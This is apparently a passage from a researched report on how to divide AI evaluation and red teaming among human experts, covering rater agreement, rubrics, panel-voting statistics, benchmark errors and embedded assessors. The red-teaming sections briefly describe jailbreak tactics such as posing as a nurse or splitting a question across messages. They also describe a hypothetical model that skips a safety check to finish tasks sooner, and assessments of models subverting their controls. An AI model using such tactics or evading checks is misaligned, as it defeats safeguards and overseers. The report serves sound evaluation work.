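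A narrower specialty might have helped a little. The researchers deliberately chose psychiatrists with different subspecialties, patients and theoretical approaches, and three child psychiatrists might have agreed more often. But whether an AI system must announce that it is an AI is a question outside psychiatry. A project could raise agreement by recruiting only psychiatrists who share Expert C's view. That would make the panel more reliable but give no more reason to think its verdicts valid.

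In a similar study, raters from a wider range of professions agreed with each other about as much as the three psychiatrists did. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 18 simulated counselling sessions by 15 people with counselling expertise, including psychologists, nurses, career counsellors and a pharmacist, who had no joint training for the task. The ICC for a single rater was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales, close to the psychiatrists' range. It was only 0.03 on the fifth, which measured how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients resisted so little that raters had hardly anything to judge on that scale.

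Averaging the panel's scores raised the estimated ICC to between 0.79 and 0.84 on the first four scales. Averaging works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it is much less useful when evaluators apply different standards. If Expert A gives a response 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither of them thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping the ratings from each approach separate. The developer then has to choose a standard openly instead of defaulting to the average.

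### Judging whole pieces of work and checking facts

Agreement also depends on what a project asks its evaluators to do. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a report or a set of slides. Professionals from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

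Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the AI system's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the gap between their scores, so if one grader picked a side and the other called a tie, that counted as half agreement. Agreement between the professionals averaged 70.8%. Two graders choosing by coin toss, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time, so 70.8% is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

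The professionals often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. The model Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two competent graders could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same slides because one cared more about presentation. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's.

In November 2026, a Google DeepMind team used a different method and obtained almost perfect agreement between experts. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe 200 professional tasks that require an AI system to read material such as blueprints, charts and medical scans. For 50 of the tasks, three experts in the field separately graded one piece of AI work against a list of criteria, rather than giving an overall verdict. Most criteria stated a fact to check, such as the correct value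 of a calculation and how far the answer could be from it. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. The team says it expected this because the criteria are objective.

The table compares these results with the others. The chance-corrected values for HealthBench and GDPval are estimates from the published agreement rates.

| Study | Evaluators | Question | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
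|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | – | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Does this response meet a written criterion? | 78% | about 0.39 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the same occupation | Which piece of work is better? | 71% | about 0.42 |
| Ashrafi and colleagues | Two lung-cancer oncologists | Does the evidence support this treatment? | 68% | 0.55 |
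| Philipp and colleagues | Ten physicians, eight from neurology departments | Is this answer correct? | 84% | 0.61 |
| Singh and colleagues | Three experts in the field | Does this work meet a mostly factual criterion? | 99.8% | 0.996 |

Small differences in the last column mean little, because the studies use different statistics and the choice of statistic can greatly affect the result. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts chose the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

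### Whether the criteria set the limit

The simplest explanation of the table is that agreement depends much more on the criteria than on who applies them. The German physicians judged questions from all of medicine, mostly outside their own specialty, and still agreed with each other more than the two oncologists did within oncology. One likely reason is that the physicians could see the flashcard's answer beside each AI answer, which showed them much of what a correct answer should contain.

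How much the same experts agree can also depend on what they are judging. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals with expertise in maternal health judged an AI assistant's replies. Their weighted kappa was 0.45 for whether the advice was correct and 0.14 for how well the assistant communicated it. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 67% to 95% across five sets of clinical tasks.

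Singh and colleagues built software to apply their criteria. It was given the finished work and the criteria, but none of the blueprints, charts or scans that the AI system had worked from, and its verdicts still matched the experts' 96.2% of the time. The criteria evidently contained most of the specialist knowledge that grading required, so a person from outside the field might have done well too. In *RubricsTree* (2026), yes-or-no criteria raised an automated grader's agreement with six clinical experts from an ICC of 0.291 to 0.876, though this does not measure how well the experts agreed with one another.

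In HealthBench, knowing the criterion hardly helped to predict whether physicians would disagree, which seems to contradict this explanation. But its criteria were much alike. AI models classified about 70% of them as normative, meaning that they called for a judgement about what a response ought to do, so HealthBench can't show how much agreement would rise with factual criteria. It does show that writing a criterion down is not enough to make physicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar result from field trials of DSM-5, the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders. Clinicians' agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, even though the manual gives structured criteria for it.

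Another possible explanation is that precise criteria produce agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to judge. Singh and colleagues used only the more heavily weighted criteria in their study of agreement, to concentrate on substantive requirements. More importantly, the experts judged only whether the work met the criteria, not whether the criteria were the right ones. One expert had already spent three to eight hours on each task, including solving it and writing the criteria, and a second expert in the same job had reviewed it. Other experts might have written different criteria. The study did not test this, because it measured only how consistently people apply a given list.

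Expert C's rule about disclaimers could easily become a factual criterion: "The response states that it is an AI and not a professional." Three psychiatrists would probably agree almost every time on whether a response met it. But Expert A would still think it was the wrong test, so the experts would disagree about what belongs in the answer key instead of how to grade the response.

The treatment plan shows how this can be dangerous. Suppose its rubric has one criterion for each drug's dose, and every dose is within the recommended range. Physicians applying the rubric could all agree to pass the plan, even though two of the drugs can cause bleeding when taken together, because no criterion covers that interaction. Writing the missing criterion requires knowing about the interaction, but almost any physician can then apply it by checking whether the plan includes both drugs.

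Both explanations could be partly right. To find out how much a rubric leaves out, researchers could have the same experts judge the same pieces of work twice, once as a whole and once against factual criteria written by somebody else. If the experts usually preferred the work with the higher rubric score, the criteria would cover most of what they cared about. If they often preferred the lower-scoring work, their written reasons would show whether the rubric had missed something important or they had just liked the formatting.

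## How to divide an evaluation among specialists

A rubric divides one large judgement into many small ones that different people can make. A division that assigns each part to evaluators with a particular specialty is called a partition. A project can partition an evaluation by field, kind of claim, rubric criterion or stage of the work, and the choice affects which errors the evaluators find.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to screen all its heart-failure patients for depression and treat those who have it. The system writes a 40-page report in favour, with five flaws:

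- It cites a trial that never took place.
- It observes that patients on antidepressants lived longer and concludes that the drugs prolonged their lives. Doctors may simply have given the drugs to healthier patients.
- It recommends the same dose for everyone, based on a trial that excluded people with severe kidney disease.
- It treats relief from depression as worth some risk of bleeding, without acknowledging that people could reasonably disagree.
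- It never explains what staff should do when screening reveals that a patient is suicidal.

### One report, four partitions

Dividing the work by field is the easiest to organise, because people already have the job titles. A cardiologist gets the chapters on the heart, a psychiatrist those on depression and a health economist those on cost. The psychiatrist would probably notice the missing advice on suicidal patients, knowing what such a plan normally contains. The problem with the dose is more likely to go unnoticed, because it appears in the psychiatrist's chapter but concerns the kidneys, and nobody may have thought to invite a nephrologist.

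An evaluation can be divided by kind of claim, so that someone good at searching the literature checks the facts, a statistician checks the methods and reasoning, and the hospital's managers and patients consider the value judgements. This saves specialists' time, because the three kinds of claim don't need equally narrow expertise. In Schunn and Anderson's experiment, psychologists who had never studied memory reasoned about it as soundly as memory researchers did, so a statistician from another branch of medicine could well catch the mistaken conclusion about longer lives. A narrower specialist also has no special authority to decide how much bleeding is acceptable.

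The main weakness of this partition is that it misses omissions. It assigns only the sentences that are in the output, so no specialist checks for the missing advice on suicide. Many sentences also mix kinds of claim. "The drug is safe" combines a factual claim about how often it causes bleeding with a judgement that this rate is acceptable.

Dividing an evaluation by rubric criterion can catch omissions if the rubric's author thought of them. *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases from 36 specialties, gives an idea of how much of a rubric needs a specialist. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some recur across cases, such as clear communication, and others are specific to the case, such as the dose of a particular drug. About 42% of the criteria belong to a single case, and about 60% appear in at most 20 cases. A project could give the recurring criteria to any physician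 and keep specialists for the rest.

ClinConsensus counts every criterion equally, however, so a response can recommend a dangerous dose and still score 29 out of 30. It tries to stop responses from earning credit for scattered good points by giving zero to any that meets fewer than ten criteria. The threshold is ten because physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases met 10.2 criteria on average. This rule lowered the scores of 11 AI models from 39.6–52.1% to 17.8–32.9%. But a response can pass the threshold and still miss the most important criterion, and the paper leaves weighting by clinical severity to future work.

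Dividing an evaluation by stage follows the steps that produced the work. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in AI research reports into three stages. During collection, an AI system may invent a source or credit a finding to the wrong paper. During analysis, it may misread the evidence or reverse cause and effect. During generalisation, it may drop a qualification or extend a result too far. The invented trial, the claim about longer lives and the dose each belong to one of these stages. A librarian could catch the invented trial before a statistician spent an hour on its results. But the value judgement doesn't clearly belong to any stage, and evaluators may have only the finished report, with no record of how the system chose its sources.

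The table gives a rough guess at which partitions would expose each flaw.

| Flaw | By field | By kind of claim | By criterion | By stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial | Perhaps | Yes | If listed | Yes |
| Mistaken claim about cause | Perhaps | Yes | If listed | Yes |
| Same dose for everyone | Only with a nephrologist | Perhaps | If listed | Yes |
| Hidden value judgement | Perhaps | Yes | If listed | No |
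| Missing advice on suicide | Yes | No | If listed | Perhaps |

A careful project would combine these ways of dividing the work. The hospital could ask a cardiologist and a psychiatrist to list what the report has to cover, a librarian to check the references, a statistician to check the reasoning, and a nephrologist to check every sentence about doses.

Even a well-chosen part can be hard to judge. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level researchers in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote reports on all six, and the researcher chose the three they felt surest about, then judged individual sentences without AI help. The sentences included 143 hidden test sentences with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors.

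The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly, or 60.8%. They therefore missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, depending on how many sound sentences they misjudged. Matching specialty to topic much more closely would be hard. The same people reached 90.9% after reviewing verdicts and evidence from a series of AI checkers, so much of what they had lacked was evidence rather than training. The work was also slow, as Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for 944 sentences from 20 reports, or at least 25 minutes a sentence.

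### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented attempt to divide an evaluation by field is Humanity's Last Exam, a test that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. They wanted questions at the limits of human knowledge because AI models were already scoring above 90% on older tests. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in 2026, nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote the 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author.

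*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sent a question to reviewers only if leading AI models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose for themselves which questions in their fields to review. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and reviewers approved the best questions in a second. But reviewers did not have to verify a question writer's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and the organisers relied partly on the public to report errors after the release.

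Later in 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own software, it estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that studies of the Earth's noble gases leave oganesson out, and that it is probably a solid and may not be noble. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

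The organisers' own estimates were lower. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, then discussed the disputed ones with the students and the authors until everyone agreed. From this they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole test. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the estimated rate was about 18%.

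That 18% depended on having several reviewers. The rate would have been 25% if the organisers had counted a question as faulty whenever a single expert objected, so more than a quarter of the disputed questions survived further review. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The lower figure isn't necessarily more valid, because question writers could rebut objections and had a reason to defend their answers. FutureHouse and the organisers were also measuring slightly different things, since an answer can conflict with one published paper and still be what most experts accept.

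### Why so many answers were wrong

The questions' narrowness probably explains some of the errors. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and a reviewer with a doctorate in biology could have no idea. Other questions came from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders can hardly check them.

However, the reviewers also had a five-minute limit, and the rule that questions had to defeat AI models favored questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. A model that replied correctly would not match it, so nearly all of these 3,500 attempts would count as too hard for AI and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The real effect was probably smaller, because writers could revise a question and try again, but the rule could still turn a low rate of honest mistakes into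 a high one before review began. The prizes gave writers another reason to look for anything that confused the models. FutureHouse blamed this incentive for trick questions so contorted that the writers themselves lost track of what they meant.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, later audited all 2,500 questions in the test and recorded the kinds of mistakes they contained. Outside experts judged the wording, the answer and the worked solution separately. AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts then decided whether to keep it. They confirmed 668 questions without changes. For faulty questions that looked fixable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections and another expert adjudicated, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The team marked the remaining 689 as uncertain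 and tagged each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

Some of the 1,143 repaired questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 had wrong answers. The 689 uncertain questions partly reflect the audit's limits. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle what was correct. They could only class a doubtful question about history as uncertain.

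Finding many of the defects required care more than a narrow specialty. In the repaired computer science questions, 94.6% of the wording faults were notation or formatting errors that changed the meaning. One chemistry question used the wrong molecular masses, so its figures were inconsistent. The answer to one physics question confused several energies and was negative when it had to be positive. Most chemists or physicists could probably have found these errors given an hour. Biology and medicine may be different, because 97.2% of the faulty answers there were simply wrong, and spotting them may have required someone who knew the topic.

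After the repairs, most models' scores rose by seven to ten percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3%. The seven models in the main results stayed in the same order, except for two that had been tied, so the errors had distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Part of the improvement may be circular, because the auditors used AI models' answers to help decide which official answers to change.

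Short reviews and the selection of trick questions therefore look like larger causes than reviewers whose specialties were too broad, but no experiment has separated these causes. Such an experiment would give reviewers from the exact specialty five minutes per question and reviewers from the broader field two hours. The results from *DeepFact* suggest that the five-minute group would do badly. Zhai and colleagues' tags also suggest a cheaper way to use narrow specialists, which is to have broader experts review the questions first and recruit specialists only for those they can't settle. Specialists would then have been needed for 689 questions, or 28% of the test.

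### Many broad evaluators or one narrow one

A project can also compensate for broad evaluators by giving each item to several of them. Suppose nine general physicians each judge correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k physicians out of nine. The sum is 90.1%, so the nine physicians are together as accurate as one specialist who is right 90% of the time. Panels of three and five would reach 78.4% and 83.7%.

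This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as a panel grows, if the members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. If they are usually wrong, adding members makes the majority less accurate. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that a large majority can then be almost certain to choose the wrong option. If each of the nine physicians were right only 40% of the time, as might happen with questions that mislead anyone outside the specialty, the majority would be right only 27% of the time.

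Most real panels mix people of different ability. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much each vote should count. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the result, a member who is right with probability p should get the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that this member is right. Using natural logarithms, the specialist's weight is log 9, or about 2.20, and each general physician's is log(7/3), or about 0.85. Two general physicians together have a weight of 1.69 and three have 2.54. The specialist should therefore outvote two of them but lose to three.

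The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. If the specialist approves an answer and two general physicians reject it, the odds that the specialist is right are 9 to 5.4, or 62%. With a third physician against, they fall to 9 to 12.7, or 41%. Both figures assume that correct and incorrect answers were equally likely beforehand. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) sketches a proof that these weights are optimal. It pairs each possible pattern of votes with its mirror image, in which everybody votes the other way. The best rule picks the more probable side of each pair, and the log-odds weights always do this.

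Giving everyone an equal vote instead can lower accuracy. If a project adds two general physicians to the specialist and goes by simple majority, accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%, because the two can overrule the specialist. Correct weights prevent this loss, but adding three general physicians to the specialist then raises accuracy only to 91%, a gain of one percentage point for three more salaries.

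Setting the correct weights also requires knowing how accurate each person is. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with the expert. In the example, a general physician would agree with the specialist only 66% of the time. A physician who took that rate as the specialist's accuracy, which is actually 90%, would give the specialist less than a third of the correct weight.

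### Shared mistakes

The nine physicians reach 90.1% only if their mistakes are independent, and people with the same training often make the same mistakes. Suppose one item in five contains a trap that catches everyone without specialist training, such as a drug interaction that medical schools don't teach. On the other items, each physician is right 87.5% of the time. Each physician's overall accuracy is still 70%, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the majority of the nine is now right only 79.8% of the time, and adding more physicians could never raise that above 80%, so one specialist who recognises the traps would do better than a hundred of these physicians.

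*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, a task with a detailed record of human answers. Because they shared errors, the nine models were worth only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and the panel did little or no better than its best member. Changing the weights didn't help, because no weighting can recover information that the votes don't contain.

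A common formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how little correlation this takes. If the average correlation between evaluators' errors is ρ, then n evaluators are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 2.1, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. Human specialists may be more or less alike than AI models, but the three cardiologists who passed the dangerous treatment plan made one mistake three times. A project gets more from a second evaluator who trained differently, even one who is slightly less accurate, than from another with the same blind spots.

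### Accuracy without an answer key

Setting the weights seems to require items with known answers, which are scarce for the hardest questions. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates evaluators' accuracy from their verdicts alone. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each evaluator with the provisional answers, to estimate how often they pass correct outputs and how often they pass wrong ones.
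3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct, so that more accurate evaluators count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

It may look as if the method creates information out of nothing. The information comes from the pattern of agreement, which is easiest to see with three evaluators. If two people with accuracies p and q make independent errors, and each is equally good with correct and incorrect outputs, then the rate a at which they agree satisfies

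2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Three evaluators form three pairs, which gives three equations for their three unknown accuracies. Suppose one evaluator agrees with each of two colleagues 66% of the time, and the colleagues agree with each other 58% of the time. If a is a pair's agreement rate, the values of 2a − 1 are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. If p is the first evaluator's accuracy, (2p − 1)² is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so p is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for each colleague. A researcher who assumed that all three do better than chance could therefore identify the specialist without knowing any of the right answers.

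Shared mistakes can reverse this result. Suppose the two colleagues are still right 70% of the time but make many of the same errors, so they agree with each other on 80% of items. Each still agrees with the specialist 66% of the time. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 71% for the specialist and 89% for the colleagues. Because the method treats agreement as a sign of competence, it would give the most weight to the two people who make the same errors. A project can guard against this by including some questions with known answers, as in Cooke's method, and checking whether the estimated accuracies match how well each person does on those questions.

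Once a project has estimated its evaluators' error rates, it can also correct the score it gives to an AI system. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If evaluators pass a share s of correct answers and a share α of incorrect ones, and they pass a share r overall, then the system's true accuracy is

θ = (r − α) / (s − α).

If evaluators pass 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, a system that is right half the time will appear to be right 55% of the time, which is fairly close, but one that is right 10% of the time will appear to be right 27% of the time. If evaluators' error rates differ by subject, the correction has to use each subject's own rates. The corrected figure is an average for the system, so the developer can't use it to identify which answers the evaluators got wrong.

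### When to stop narrowing

Narrower specialists cost more and are harder to find, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them per item. The table shows a hypothetical project that can afford nine general physicians per item, one specialist whose experience matches the item exactly, or something in between. The second-to-last column assumes that evaluators' errors are independent. The last column assumes that half of each evaluator's errors are shared by everyone at the same level of specialization.

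| Scope | Accuracy of one evaluator | Evaluators per item | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any physician | 70% | 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| Specialty | 80% | 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Subspecialty | 85% | 3 | 93.9% | 90.8% |
| Exact match | 90% | 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The project should narrow each evaluator's scope until the gain in accuracy no longer outweighs the loss from having fewer evaluators per item. If errors are independent, the best scope is the specialty, and narrowing it further makes each evaluator better but the panel slightly worse. If evaluators share errors, the best scope is one level narrower than the specialty because additional evaluators add less. The narrowest scope is not the best in either case.

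Sorting mistakes are another reason to stop dividing early. If specialists judge 90% of items correctly in their own specialty but only 60% outside it, sending one item in ten to the wrong specialist lowers overall accuracy to 87%. When only one specialist judges each item, no colleague can make up for this loss. Narrower categories also create more boundaries, so more items could go to the wrong specialist.

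A project can apply the rule by trying two neighbouring levels of specialization on a few hundred items with known answers and comparing panels that cost the same. It needs to compare whole panels because testing evaluators one at a time would always favour the narrower specialist and would not reveal shared errors. Some parts of the evaluation will also need narrower specialists than others. A librarian can check whether the trial in the hospital's report exists, but it may be worth paying a nephrologist to check the dose for patients with severe kidney disease, and perhaps a second one who trained elsewhere.

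## How to divide red teaming among specialists

If a project divides grading badly, the wrong people read some of the outputs, but somebody still reads each one. Red-teamers must think of the requests themselves, so if a project divides their work badly, they may miss whole kinds of request, and there will be no bad outputs to reveal the gap.

The main purpose of red teaming is to find failures that nobody has listed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company had used outside experts since 2022. People testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A rubric would have caught this only if its author had already thought of it. OpenAI also used outside red-teamers to look for ways around its safeguards, supply knowledge its staff lacked and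 give an independent opinion.

### Three skills

Red teaming requires drawing out a behaviour, recognising that it is dangerous and judging how serious it is. In a test of an AI medical assistant, a security tester might know how to get an answer the assistant first refused to give, perhaps by posing as a nurse or splitting the question across several messages. A pharmacist would recognise that the dose in the answer could harm someone with kidney disease. A hospital's head of medication safety might best judge how often staff would catch such a mistake before a patient took the drug.

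Few people have all three skills, but a project can divide the work among people who each have some of them. Suppose a security tester can draw out 80% of the assistant's failures but recognises only 40% of those that appear, while a pharmacist can draw out 30% and recognises 90% of those that appear. Working alone, the tester would find 32% of the failures and the pharmacist 27%. Together, their separate findings would cover about 50%, if their successes are independent. If the tester wrote the requests and the pharmacist read the answers, they would find 72%.

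Ahmad and colleagues expected red teaming to become harder. As models handle more advanced subjects, people need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is, which calls for narrower subject specialists. As safeguards improve, it takes more effort to get a harmful output at all, which calls for people who specialise in attacking AI systems. Pairing the two kinds of specialist should therefore become more useful.

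Judging how serious a harm is can be harder to assign to a specialty. Even three psychiatrists, judging responses within their own field, agreed poorly about the severity and likelihood of harm. Seriousness can also depend on facts from outside the field. In late 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated Beam's dangers by whether the model would add materially to the dangers of comparable open models. A biologist can judge whether Beam's answers are correct, but this rating also requires knowing what the other models can do.

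Experiments can replace some of this judgement. Reflection compared how much two open models, Beam and Kimi K3, helped novices with planning for a biological threat. The trial had only 20 participants and no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

### How developers recruit and assign experts

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know what the model can probably do. Ideally, they write questions for each area about what the risk is, who might cause it and who would suffer. Then they recruit people suited to those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misleading images and bias. The recruits may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms,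 and a team may also need a mix of languages, ages and locations.

The drawback is that the first division into areas reflects what the company already suspects. Outside experts can add areas or make them more specific, but their instructions determine how freely they can do so. For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets red-teamers test whatever they choose. More structured projects may set the subjects and threats in advance, which makes results easier to compare but discourages red-teamers from looking elsewhere.

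The areas can also be much wider than a specialty. The paper's illustrative list has one area for the natural sciences and one for medicine and healthcare. A team of five cardiologists would nominally cover the medical area. They could check for invented citations and overconfident answers, two of the problems listed, but might never ask about antidepressants.

Later accounts of outside testing name organisations and areas of risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on outside testing. It cited its system card for o3, the document in which it describes that model's abilities and risks. For GPT-5, OpenAI described outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, among other areas.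 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as Apollo's part of the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Labels like these show how a developer divided the work, but not how well the testers' expertise matched it. A "laboratory planning" team could be made up of virologists or chemists. Ahmad and colleagues treat the testers' backgrounds and focus areas as something a developer might choose to disclose. Publishing the areas that the red team considered but did not test would also help, because readers could otherwise take the lack of reported failures there as a sign of safety.

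### Experts tested on their own subjects

A project can measure how much specialists know before relying on them to recognise a dangerous answer. The fairest way is to give each expert only questions from their own area, so that a low score can't be due to questions outside their specialty. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports expert baselines measured this way for two of the four knowledge tests that Reflection used.

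| Test | Questions | Human score | Beam's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Median below 33%, on matched questions | 48.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Median below 31%, on matched questions | 61% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% for experts | 52% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Mean below 14% for biologists with PhDs | 37.9% |

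The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory knowledge. Subject-matter experts developed and validated the questions. All 13 models that Reflection tested scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human reference score of 31%. Each person answered only a subset of questions tailored to their own subject, so the comparison is between one model and a panel of typical specialists. One specialist attempting all 100 questions would probably score below 31%.

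Experts can score 31% and still judge most statements correctly, because the test asks people to select every correct statement from a list and gives no credit for a partly correct selection. Suppose each question has seven statements (questions in the molecular biology and virology tests have four to ten). If a person judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect selection is p⁷. A score of 31% then corresponds to judging about 85% of statements correctly, and Beam's 61% to about 93%.

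Scores on single statements and scores on whole sets of statements both matter for evaluation. An expert who is right about 85% of single statements is useful for checking one claim, but would judge all seven claims in a longer answer correctly only 31% of the time. The task is also close to grading, since people decide whether statements are true rather than produce them, so it is hard to dismiss the low scores by arguing that judging is easier than doing.

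If the expert and the higher-scoring model disagree over a statement, the model would be right about 70% of the time, based on the same rough figures and assuming that their mistakes are independent. A project that always let the expert overrule the model would therefore make its answer key worse. In red teaming, an expert who wrongly thinks a dangerous answer wouldn't work may report it as harmless.

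These scores don't show how well the same people would judge with more time, references or a colleague to consult. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, did much better once they had evidence to review. Reflection also cautions that its tests measure knowledge, not success in a laboratory. A low baseline is a good reason to give matched experts better evidence rather than replace them with less closely matched ones.

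### Dividing the work between institutions

In late 2026, AI developers began to bring outside organisations into their offices as embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the case for this. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every system in use.

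On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | Agreed scope |
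|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would detect it. Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the quality of its monitoring |
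| Transluce | Whether selected internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Six weeks |

This plan divides the work by institution, and the scopes mostly follow types of AI misbehaviour and methods of finding it. Some scopes overlap. Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR all examine training, which is useful because they work differently and may have different blind spots. OpenAI chose to focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so other testers would have to cover questions outside these scopes, such as whether a released chatbot gives safe medical advice.

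Gaps between the four scopes could leave some failures unreported even if all four organizations do their jobs well. Suppose a model in one of OpenAI's smaller training runs learns to skip a slow safety check to finish its tasks sooner. METR's first assessment covers only the largest run. Apollo Research might decide that a shortcut taken for speed is not subversion. Goodfire would see it only if its researchers were studying that run. Transluce might notice that OpenAI's tests don't look for such shortcuts, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

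OpenAI has a lot of influence over where these gaps are. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. Its staff know the systems best, but an outside assessor is most useful where the staff haven't thought to look.

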